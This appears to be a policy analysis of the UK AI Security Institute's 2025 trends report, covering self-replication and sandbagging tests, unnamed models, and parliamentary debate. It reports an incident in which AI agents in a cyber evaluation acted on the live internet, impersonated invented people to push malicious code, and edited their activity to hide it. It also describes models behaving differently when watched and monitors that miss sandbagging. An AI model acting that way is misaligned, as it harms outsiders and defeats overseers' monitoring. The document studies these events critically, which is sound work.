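In the chapter, AISI wrote that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". It left this judgement out of the executive summary, where the only reassurance is that there is "not yet evidence" of models trying to self-replicate spontaneously. This was a poor choice, because many people read only the summary.

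Transformer called self-replication a "particularly concerning" area, but it reported both scores and both caveats, and explained that models had trouble with the later stages. Its phrase "in just two years" makes the rise sound a little faster than it was. The Guardian led with the findings on emotional support, but also reported that two models had passed 60% and that AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

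The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, cited the report ahead of a debate on AI safety in January 2026. It quoted only a heading from the executive summary, which says that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving", and left out the scores and the "unlikely" caveat. But the same passage also reassured readers that experts agreed AI systems could not currently undermine human control. The Library took this from the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate review by a large group of experts, and its October 2025 update.

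| Text | Self-replication scores | Success in real conditions unlikely | Unprompted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, chapter on loss of control | Yes | Yes | "Limited evidence" outside controlled settings |
| AISI, executive summary | Yes | No | "Not yet evidence" of attempts |
| UK government press release | No | No | None "harmful or spontaneous" |
| Transformer | Yes | Yes | "Not yet evidence" of attempts |
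| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | No spontaneous attempts |
| House of Lords Library | No | No, but current AI cannot undermine control | Not mentioned |

### "Harmful or spontaneous behaviour"

AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous self-replication or sandbagging, which left open the possibility that this could change or that AISI had missed something. The UK government dropped that caution in its press release, stating that no models "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

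Taken literally, the government's sentence is also wrong. In the safeguard tests, some models answered malicious requests without a jailbreak, which is surely harmful behaviour. AISI also found a few cases of models detecting that they were being evaluated and acting differently. The government's sentence follows one about autonomy, so it probably meant that no model had tried to escape human control, but a reader of the press release could easily take it as a general assurance.

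Computer Weekly and UKTN both repeated the claim. UKTN left out the finding of early signs of autonomy, then wrote that tracking "these early signs" was essential.

AISI had checked fairly carefully for one of the two behaviours, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for models reasoning about sandbagging and found no cases. AISI conceded that models might be sandbagging in ways the monitor could not detect. Its detection methods became less accurate when it told a larger model to sandbag on a complex task, perhaps because a deliberate failure can look like an honest mistake.

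AISI described no similar search for attempts at self-replication. Such attempts would probably be harder to hide, since a model would have to acquire computing power and move large files. The lack of any known case is therefore some evidence that none has occurred, but weaker evidence than the government's unqualified statement implies.

### Whether the tests belong in an official report

Sceptics can reasonably question why these results were given so much prominence and what the public should learn from a score of 60% for self-replication. In its factsheet, the government promised a "clear, authoritative picture" of what AI systems can and cannot do, so the score sounds like an official measurement of a danger. Yet AISI conceded in its blog post that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in reality, or that it would try.

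The House of Lords Library's account of the wider debate gives the sceptics some support. The Library reported that experts disagree about when, "if ever", AI systems actively undermining human control will become a significant risk. It cited a July 2023 article in The Economist in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and others argued that fears about AI's existential risk were overdone. Given its date, the article concerns AI risk in general and is not a response to AISI's tests.

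The Library also described a passive form of loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI properly because it works too fast or because they trust it too much. Self-replication tests don't measure this. The report's section on finance-related tools that connect AI agents to outside services is more relevant. AISI examined over 1,000 of these tools and found that new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of just reading data. AISI did not check whether the tools worked as their publishers claimed, but the publishers were offering them for real use.

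AISI replies to the sceptics that the likelihood of losing control is uncertain but the outcome could be catastrophic and irreversible, so the necessary skills are worth tracking early. Waiting for a model to complete every stage would leave little time to prepare. Scores for separate stages help by showing which obstacles still hold models back. Ministers had accepted the general argument. The day before the report came out, Narayan said in a written parliamentary answer that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention", wording almost identical to AISI's. The term "loss of control" does not appear in the press release.

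The sceptics' criticisms of the report's presentation are stronger than their criticisms of its tests. AISI could have answered much of the sceptical case by putting "unlikely to succeed" next to the 60% in the summary. The objection that the danger is speculative is harder to answer, because skills tests can't show what models will do when nobody has asked them to misbehave. A different kind of test produced some evidence on that question the following summer.

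### The August 2026 disclosure

On 4 August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* revealed that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had run seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. AISI's totals imply the following breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
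|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. This is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs affected each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no harm, but it admitted that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

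AISI's own choices made the incident possible. It had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within its intended scope. But agents also went beyond that scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

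None of this was self-replication. AISI had started every agent, and it described no case of an agent copying itself to another machine or trying to break out of its test environment. The notes agents left for other agents let one run influence the next, but they did not create new agents. Scientific American's headline, *AI agents went rogue again*, is a little misleading, because the agents were still pursuing the goal AISI had set. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2026) put more of the responsibility on the evaluators, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

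Mythos 5 behaved harmfully in an AISI test, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The incident makes the government's broader reassurance look badly out of date, but it does not contradict AISI's December 2025 statement, which concerned self-replication and sandbagging in earlier models.

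It also exposed a problem with the word "spontaneous", which may make readers picture a model that suddenly decides to escape. These agents deceived people because deception seemed useful for finishing an assigned job. A model could conceivably copy itself for the same reason, which would meet AISI's definition of self-replication even if the model had no independent wish to spread.

AISI discovered the behaviour when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems; nobody was monitoring the test for it. AISI then began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. A claim that no model has misbehaved in testing is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it, and AISI's monitoring in July 2026 was inadequate.

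### Was it a fluke or a stunt?

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that some commentators had wondered whether this and similar incidents were stunts to show off the developers' new tools. This seems unlikely in AISI's case, because the institute, a government body, had to admit that its own test had targeted members of the public, and it planned an independent review by METR. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged three other incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access.

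A more serious defence is that Mythos 5 may have thought everyone involved was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets weren't real, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They concluded that evaluators should take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning suggests it believes it is in a simulation.

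AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra model took unsanctioned action more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI simulated every action this time and again switched off the model's cyber filters, so the result shows what the model would attempt, but not whether the public version could succeed.

These findings strengthen the case for watching how models behave, but they don't update the 60% figure. AISI does not seem to have published self-replication scores newer than those from the third quarter of 2025, so its judgement that a real attempt would probably fail still rests on results more than a year old. An October 2026 Otago Daily Times headline, *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, suggests that at least one developer thinks this judgement may soon be out of date. Published scores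 for each stage of the same tests, run on current models, would be a better guide than a developer's warning.

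## Unnamed models and cooperation with AI companies: developers' responses and critics' objections

AISI did not name the models on the charts in its December 2025 report. Readers can't tell whose safeguards an expert broke in 10 minutes, or whose models scored over 60% on the self-replication tests, so no company has had to answer for those results in public. By contrast, when AISI disclosed the August 2026 incident, it named the two models that had acted against outsiders and counted what each had done.

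### What the arrangement gains and costs

AISI's red-teamers report the weaknesses they find to the company so that it can fix them before an attacker exploits them. Companies "try to fix it, report something back to us", Davies says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times feature. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published three months before the Trends Report, AISI described its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It said their purposes were to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers secure their systems, and it did not mention informing the public.

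The main benefit of cooperating with AI companies is access to their models. According to The Star, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Companies also learn about problems they need to fix. Beaumont wrote that biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025, but did not say how many the companies had fixed. Some secrecy is clearly justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers.

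Outsiders can't check the figures because AISI didn't name the models. If it had named the model that scored about 61% on its biology questions, other researchers could have tested that model on their own questions. They could not have reproduced AISI's score without its private questions, but they could have seen whether the model also beat specialists on other questions.

Nobody can hold a company to the results either, because the report doesn't name the models. AISI wrote that "basic and widely accessible jailbreaks" worked on some very recent systems, and that differences between systems usually came down to companies' effort, resources and decisions. This is a criticism of particular companies, and anyone choosing a chatbot for a school or hospital could have used the names. AISI did name OpenAI and Anthropic in the same chapter, but only as examples of companies with good defences.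 The reason may be innocent, since both companies had already publicised those methods, but readers still can't tell which companies did badly.

### What the companies said

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not seem to have responded publicly to the report in statements, blog posts or the documents they publish with new models, though those documents may mention it in passing. The UK government quoted a minister and AISI's chief technology officer in its press release, but nobody from an AI company.

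This silence does not show that the companies agreed with the report. A company might have had to reveal which model was its own to dispute a pooled figure, and one with weak safeguards had good reason to stay quiet. The companies may also have already known the results, because AISI had been sharing its findings with them.

Three AI developers made statements around the same time about working with AISI or about third-party testing, but these weren't responses to the report. Google DeepMind and AISI announced a research agreement on 11 December 2025, a week before the report came out. Microsoft and AISI announced a partnership on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the American think tank CEPA, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", but he was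 talking about such testing in general. These statements suggest that the companies value working with AISI, but they don't show that any company accepts the 40-fold figure or the self-replication scores.

On the day the report was released, the trade body techUK published only a neutral summary. It repeated AISI's call for "rigorous and independent evaluations" without saying whether its members agreed or whether such tests should be compulsory. It did not object to the models being unnamed, which is unsurprising because techUK represents technology companies.

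### Unnamed models and withheld tasks

Critics have said little about the report itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, British and American research bodies that study the social effects of AI, both criticised AI testing before December 2025, but neither appears to have published a response to the report. Most of the relevant objections concern AISI or AI evaluation in general.

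On anonymity and secrecy, the most useful yardstick is *Evaluation Cards* (2026), an academic proposal for what evaluators should disclose. It is not aimed at AISI, but its questions are easy to apply to the report:

| What evaluators should disclose | What AISI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Limits on access | API access, sometimes before release, and often no fine-tuning |
| Whether they tested the version the public gets | Sometimes not, but AISI did not say for which models |
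| When they ran the tests and who received the results | Government and companies saw results first; no dates for individual tests |
| How they dealt with the risk of selective reporting | Some results are subsets, with little explanation of the choice |
| How they balanced openness against misuse | A brief statement that AISI withheld details to prevent misuse |
| A way to verify withheld material later | None |

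AISI did reasonably well on access and poorly on selective reporting. It published results for only 11 of 20 self-replication tasks and for only three of nine flags in its cyber range. AISI may have had good reasons for both choices, but readers had to take them on trust.

*Evaluation Cards* also suggests a way for evaluators to keep information secret without asking for complete trust. They can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file, and the code will no longer match if anyone alters the file. AISI could have listed each model with its scores, added random text so that nobody could guess the contents, and published the hash of the resulting file. If it later showed the file to an auditor or the public, they could confirm that the list had not changed, though not that the scores were right.

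AISI defended leaving out the names by saying it wanted to show overall trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". This is a good reason to omit them from the capability charts, because it hardly matters who made the best models when the question is whether they improved between 2023 and 2025. The defense is weak for the safeguards chapter, where the 40-fold figure compares two specific models.

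AISI's reason for withholding tasks, to prevent misuse, is stronger, because a detailed test of virus recovery would contain dangerous information. But that reason doesn't apply to some of what AISI left out, such as the number of people in its uplift study.

### Dependence on goodwill

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes the fullest case against AISI's reliance on voluntary access and, unlike most critics, cites the report. Rost, of the Superintelligence Governance Institute, rated six arrangements for overseeing AI on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". AISI's rating for corrigibility was "failing". Corrigibility here means whether an outside body has the authority to correct, restrict or stop an AI system. AISI can't block a release or make a company change a model, and a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes.

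But Rost rated AISI "adequate" on accountability, partly because of the report, which Rost lists among the publications that make AISI more transparent than any voluntary regime. Rost is therefore criticising AISI's powers, and counts the report in AISI's favour. Rost overstates the report's findings in one respect, writing that it documented capabilities "exceeding evaluator expertise". AISI compared models with specialists on particular tests, which doesn't show that its own staff can no longer understand what they are testing. Rost also acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

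Rost's most practical point was that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses AISI access. Access broke down five months later. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly, citing Politico's unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the White House made the request because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

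The Trump administration then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. They call AISI "highly effective" but argue that it can no longer assume it will get early access and should do more than test models before release. The episode also showed that AISI depends on the goodwill of both the companies and a foreign government.

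None of this affected the December 2025 report, but it could affect a later edition. If AISI lost access to a leading model for several months, its line for the best score so far might stay flat only because that model was missing. Readers would notice the absence if the chart named the models, but without names they could mistake the flat line for a slowdown in AI progress.

A separate worry is that AISI works too closely with the companies to judge them fairly. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships" and warned against superficial checks that would lead to AI systems being declared safe too early. The statement came ten months before the report and was about AISI's change of name and its work with the defence ministry.

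*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes a similar argument about evaluators in general, including those that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to embed in their offices. It warns that testing on the companies' terms will come to serve the companies' purposes, and notes that there have already been tensions over publishing findings. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that external reviews of companies' models were "far from independent", but this was a criticism of the companies.

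AISI has a good reply to the charge that it declares models safe. In October 2024, it wrote that the science was "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe, and the report does not certify any model. AISI has answered the objection about its independence less fully. It argued that outside evaluators are legitimate because they have no conflicts of interest and can choose which risks to test. AISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't need the companies' money, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, but it still needs access to the companies' models. Beaumont attributed the companies' continued cooperation to tests that were "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". That may be true, but outsiders can't reproduce most of the tests in the report, and good tests did not prevent the interruption in September.

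There is little sign that depending on AI companies has made AISI timid. It reported jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and in 2026 it published damaging findings about named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But The Star reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the unpublished results are more or less flattering than the published ones.

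AISI has not asked for powers to end its dependence. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a government amendment in October that would allow inspection and testing of AI companies anywhere in the world. In December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he feared that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. His fear has some basis, given how easily the White House interrupted AISI's access, but by citing it he in effect accepts the critics' description of Britain's position.

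### A government marking its own work

No prominent critic seems to have accused the government in print of using the report to advertise itself, but the government came close to admitting that it had done so. In its factsheet, the government said one of its aims was to "highlight the world‑leading technical work" of AISI, and it promised the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. In its press release, it called AISI the world's "flagship" state-backed evaluator. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also promote the AI industry.

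The government exaggerated AISI's success in the press release with the 40-fold figure, and a self-interested AISI might do the same, since improving safeguards suggest that its work is useful. It might also overstate alarming capabilities, which suggest that the country needs more of that work. Its good news and its bad news therefore both deserve some checking.

### What the report left out

AISI limited its chapter on society to effects "closely coupled with capability progress", rather than "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The report has nothing on jobs, wages, energy or water. That limit is sensible for an institute that tests models, since test scores can't show how AI will affect employment. The UK government was less careful in its press release, which wrote of AI delivering growth and new jobs and supporting cleaner energy, although AISI had published no evidence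 on any of these.

The critics' objections about scope are again mostly general. Rost objected that AISI had dropped bias, discrimination and broader social harms from its remit, and questioned whose concerns it serves. Rost is right about bias, but the claim about social harms is too broad because the report covers political persuasion and emotional dependence.

In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that laboratory tests are useful but "do not provide the full story", according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*. It wanted tests designed for particular uses of AI, and regulators with powers to scrutinise models and possibly block their release. AISI accepted the limits of laboratory tests in its own caveats, but it was not set up to exercise those regulatory powers.

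AISI has since done a little work on the economy. In February 2026 it published a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. By late November, AISI had listed no post on AI's use of energy or water.

### Named models and the missing second edition

AISI has often named the models it tests, both before and since the report:

| Date | Models named | Subject |
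|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tests before release |
| December 2024 | o1 | Tests before release |
| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others | Self-replication |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Whether models behave as intended |
| December 2025 | None, in the report | Trends across more than 30 models |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber |
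| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber, including safeguards |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 | Cyber |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened cyber range |

AISI therefore chose to leave the models unnamed in this report, and it had named three Anthropic models only three weeks earlier. The 2026 reports also weaken the argument that companies will cooperate only if AISI keeps their names out of its results. AISI published a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and within months it was testing GPT-6 Astra with the model's cyber filters switched off, presumably with OpenAI's help.

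These reports resolve the objection for cyber security, where outsiders can now compare AISI's findings with other tests of the same models, but not for the December 2025 figures, whose models are still unnamed. AISI had named some models in biology and self-replication before the report. It published biology results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and its RepliBench paper of April 2025 gave self-replication scores for named models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring highest. Readers can compare those scores with the report's self-replication chart, since the tasks overlap, but they still can't tell which two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. As late as May 2026, the New York Times agreed not to name a chatbot that had given AISI's testers instructions for making anthrax. That was reasonable for a weakness attackers could still use. Continued secrecy is harder to defend for the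 two models in the 40-fold comparison, the newer of which came out in 2025.

AISI's named evaluations also cover companies unevenly. As of late November 2026, AISI had listed no evaluation devoted to a model from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. Most of the scrutiny that names a developer has been of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of AISI's closest partners, so a company that reads only the headlines might conclude that cooperation brings bad publicity.

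A second edition could have named the models behind the trends. AISI wrote that it aimed to publish "regular editions", and the UK government said more firmly that the report was "now becoming a regular publication". Neither gave an interval, so AISI has not missed a deadline. But its blog listed no second edition in late November 2026, and when it published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, its website banner still advertised the Trends Report. The separate 2026 posts are more recent and more open, but they use different tasks and computing limits, so readers can't simply add their scores to the old charts.

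## Use of the report in UK and international policy debate

The UK government wrote in its press release that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", and in a factsheet issued the same day that it would "inform policy decisions". The two statements are compatible, since test results can inform a decision without recommending one, but they left every side free to draw its own conclusions. The disclaimer was the government's, although Computer Weekly attributed it to AISI. AISI came closer to making recommendations when it ended the report by calling for safeguards that keep up with AI's capabilities and for "rigorous and independent evaluations". It did not say whether the law should require them, which was what British politicians disagreed about most.

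Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2025, according to the House of Lords Library, the government said it also intended to make AISI a statutory body. It had done neither by the time the report came out. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time, told MPs in early December 2025 that she was thinking about "specific areas" for action rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

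Ministers defended regulation "at the point of use", under which existing regulators supervise AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, deals with AI in medical devices, but no regulator supervises the development of the underlying model.

The House of Lords discussed advanced AI on 8, 26 and 29 January and 3 February 2026. Peers mentioned AISI on all four days, but only one quoted the report.

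### Lord Hunt and the worst case

In the first debate, three weeks after publication, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The Library's briefing for the debate quoted the report. However, none of the 12 peers who spoke before the minister mentioned it, though six mentioned the institute, according to the official record as republished by Parallel Parliament (2026).

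Fairfax wanted the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as an extinction threat, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international ban. He and his allies relied mainly on the opinions of prominent people, including the head of MI5, Nobel laureates and the chiefs of AI companies. Fairfax said, for instance, that the chief executive of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. That figure is a guess, whereas AISI's test scores are measurements, but those scores can't be used to estimate the likelihood of extinction, which was Fairfax's concern.

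Peers who wanted a stronger AISI didn't use the report either. Baroness Kidron asked for the institute to have more autonomy and power. Baroness Harding praised its work but complained that it studied what models do rather than what they should do, an objection that more test results would not meet. She wanted something like the Warnock committee, which settled the ethics of embryo research in the 1980s before the science had caught up.

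At question time on 26 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath told the House of Lords that AISI had warned of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. AISI did use those words, but it wrote that "unintended behaviour" by models could have this result in a worst-case scenario. Hunt left out "unintended behaviour" and had just been discussing superintelligence, so his quotation seems to be about superintelligence. The report discusses artificial general intelligence, but not superintelligence.

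Three days later, Hunt quoted the passage again when he opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. This time he attributed it to AISI's December report and gave both sentences in full, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. He left out AISI's next remarks, that many experts take the possibility seriously and that it is uncertain. That uncertainty was at odds with his introduction, in which he said that no one "should be in any doubt about the risks". The omission is a fairly mild distortion, because Hunt kept the words "worst-case scenario" and AISI also wrote that such a severe outcome deserved close attention.

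A bigger problem is that the passage comes from the introduction to the chapter on loss of control, where AISI explains why it runs these tests, and isn't a finding. Hunt could have quoted the results, such as the rise in self-replication scores, but then he would also have had to address AISI's view that a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. His quotation is good evidence that a government body thought the risk worth watching, but not that AISI's tests had found the danger getting closer. Listeners might well have assumed that AISI, as a testing institute, was reporting test results.

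The passage also gives no reason to prefer a moratorium to other responses, such as more research or compulsory testing, so Hunt used other material to argue for one. He pointed out that countries had agreed a landmark nuclear treaty in the 1980s and a ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if everyone else joined in.

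The ten peers who spoke before the minister were evenly split. Five broadly supported a moratorium or ban, and five opposed one or doubted that it would work. Seven of the ten mentioned AISI, and they did so on both sides:

- Lord Tarassenko said that after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, he thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.
- Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that stopping work in the West would let North Korea or al-Qaeda get there first. He wanted heavy investment in the kind of work AISI does, including research into "kill switches".
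- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but out of reach while Donald Trump was president. She wanted AISI to lead a public consultation, partly because it was separate from government and people would trust it more. AISI is part of the government.
- Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported a ban, complained that AISI had only advisory powers.

These speakers therefore relied far more on AISI's reputation than on its results. Nobody cited the models' difficulty with the later stages of self-replication, which could have supported an argument against Hunt, or AISI's finding that weak safeguards usually reflect a company's own choices, which could have supported the case for compulsory testing.

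The campaign group ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence and has the support of more than 100 parliamentarians, helped several of these speakers. Hunt thanked it for its support, and Fairfax said it had helped him prepare his speech. The group may have pointed Hunt to the passage in the report, but there is no record that it did. Neither Fairfax nor Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, who also thanked the group on 29 January, quoted the report.

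### The number ministers used

Ministers cited AISI in all four sittings, usually to show that the government was already dealing with the risks. The figure they used most often was the number of models AISI had tested.

| Date | Speaker | What they took from AISI | What they used it for | Explicit citation of the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lord Leong, for the government | More than 30 frontier models tested | Defending the current approach | No |
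| 26 January | Lord Hunt | Worst-case loss of control, shortened | Asking for international talks on safety controls | Quoted, but not named |
| 26 January | Baroness Lloyd, minister | A "sharp rise" in capabilities over 18 months | Answering a question about jobs | No |
| 29 January | Lord Hunt | Worst-case loss of control, in full | Asking for a moratorium | Yes |
| 29 January | Baroness Lloyd | More than 30 models tested | Defending voluntary cooperation | No |
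| 3 February | Lord Leong | More than 30 tests in "the last couple of months" | Answering a call for an expert commission | No |

The last entry matches the Hansard text that Parallel Parliament reproduces, although it looks like an error made in summarising the debate. Leong told the House that AISI tested frontier models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, and had conducted more than 30 such tests in the previous couple of months.

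AISI had described research on more than 30 systems over two years. Thirty in two months would be more than ten times that rate. Leong probably combined two separate facts, that the report covered more than 30 models and that it had come out less than two months earlier. He had given the figure correctly on 8 January. AISI may well have run more than 30 individual tests that winter, because it puts each model through many tasks, but the report does not give that number.

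Leong's mention of "red lines" is harder to explain as a slip of the tongue. A red line is a limit that a model must not cross, and AISI set no such limits in the report. It published scores for self-replication without saying what score would be unacceptable. The only thresholds it mentioned were the companies' own, which it uses when it assesses chemical and biological abilities. A peer listening to Leong could reasonably have concluded that the government had set a limit on self-replication and was checking models against it. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the absence of defined risk thresholds first among the gaps in British policy.

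Lloyd's answer of 26 January also departed from the report, if that was her source. A peer had asked what risks superintelligent AI posed to the economy and the labour market. Lloyd replied that AISI had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over the past 18 months, "with continued growth almost certain". AISI had covered two years, warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast and written that the trajectory remained uncertain. Growth did continue in 2026, as she predicted, but she made AISI sound more certain than it had been in December. Her answer also did not address jobs, which the report does not cover.

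Ministers did not need the report to find the figure of 30 models, since Narayan had told the Commons on 10 December, eight days before publication, that AISI had tested over 30 models. He also used a sentence that appeared almost unchanged in the factsheet, about using AISI's findings to "strengthen model safeguards in partnership with AI companies". On 8 January Leong described a "long-term, science-led approach" to AI risk, another phrase from the factsheet.

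Officials presumably drafted these lines for repeated use, as they do on most subjects, so similar wording is poor evidence of influence. Lloyd said on 29 January that one of AISI's priorities was tracking abilities that would help AI evade human control, which is very close to a sentence in the report. She may have taken it from the report, or both may have come from standard departmental wording.

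### Does AISI's testing support regulation at the point of use?

Lloyd argued on 29 January that close collaboration with AI companies had allowed AISI to test more than 30 models, and that the government thought this "the best way to proceed". The number shows that companies had cooperated, but not that they would continue to when they had a strong reason not to. Access to new models broke down for a time that September.

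AISI's testing is also an odd argument for point-of-use regulation, because AISI examines the model itself, often before anyone is using it. If a model has a universal jailbreak, a hospital regulator can tell hospitals to be careful with it, but only the developer can fix it. Clement-Jones had put this objection to Leong on 8 January, asking whether the government's approach gave developers "a free pass". Leong answered that AI had several layers, such as infrastructure, data and models, and that the government had to be careful about which to regulate. He personally doubted that a single bill could cover everything.

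That is a reasonable argument against one law for all AI, but a weak answer to people who wanted the narrow law Labour had promised for the few most powerful models. The government's position left room for such a law, since ministers usually said that the "vast majority" of AI, not all of it, should be regulated at the point of use. Tarassenko suggested consulting on whether to put AISI on a statutory footing and legally compel companies to open their models for testing. Lloyd did not commit to this and said she couldn't speculate about legislation.

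She said that AISI's testing was making models safer, and there was evidence for this, since companies had fixed weaknesses AISI had found. But neither Lloyd nor Leong told peers that AISI had also broken the safeguards of every system it had tried, and no peer brought this up. It was the report's most inconvenient result for a minister defending voluntary arrangements.

### The same arguments before publication

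The Commons debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, eight days before AISI published the report. Another campaign group, PauseAI, helped Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who opened the debate. Comparing this debate with those in the Lords gives a rough idea of what the report changed. The Commons speeches below are in the transcript on Westminster Brief.

| Argument | Commons, before the report | Lords, after the report |
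|---|---|---|
| AISI depends too much on companies' goodwill | Mohamed | Tarassenko, Clement-Jones |
| AISI needs stronger powers | Shockat Adam | Kidron |
| The world should ban or pause superintelligence | One MP, citing leading AI scientists | Fairfax, Hunt and others |
| Labour should keep its promise of binding rules | Several MPs | Clement-Jones and others |
| Most AI should be regulated at the point of use | Narayan | Leong, Lloyd |
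| AISI has tested more than 30 models | Narayan | Leong, Lloyd |
| AISI itself says loss of control could be catastrophic | Nobody | Hunt |

Only the last row is new. The report gave one peer a quotation from an official British source, which carried some weight in the debate because ministers often praise that source. On 26 January, Lloyd replied that the government took AISI's research "very seriously", then repeated the case for point-of-use regulation.

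Nobody in these four sittings quoted the report's eight-month doubling time, its comparison with PhD-level experts, the 40-fold difference in jailbreak effort or the self-replication scores. The report's findings could have clarified some of the claims made in the Commons. One MP said in December that a third of British adults had relied on chatbots for mental health advice. AISI's survey produced the same fraction a week later, but for a much broader category of use. Another MP worried about technologies that "appear to be able to self-replicate", a subject on which AISI's chapter describes the steps models could and couldn't manage.

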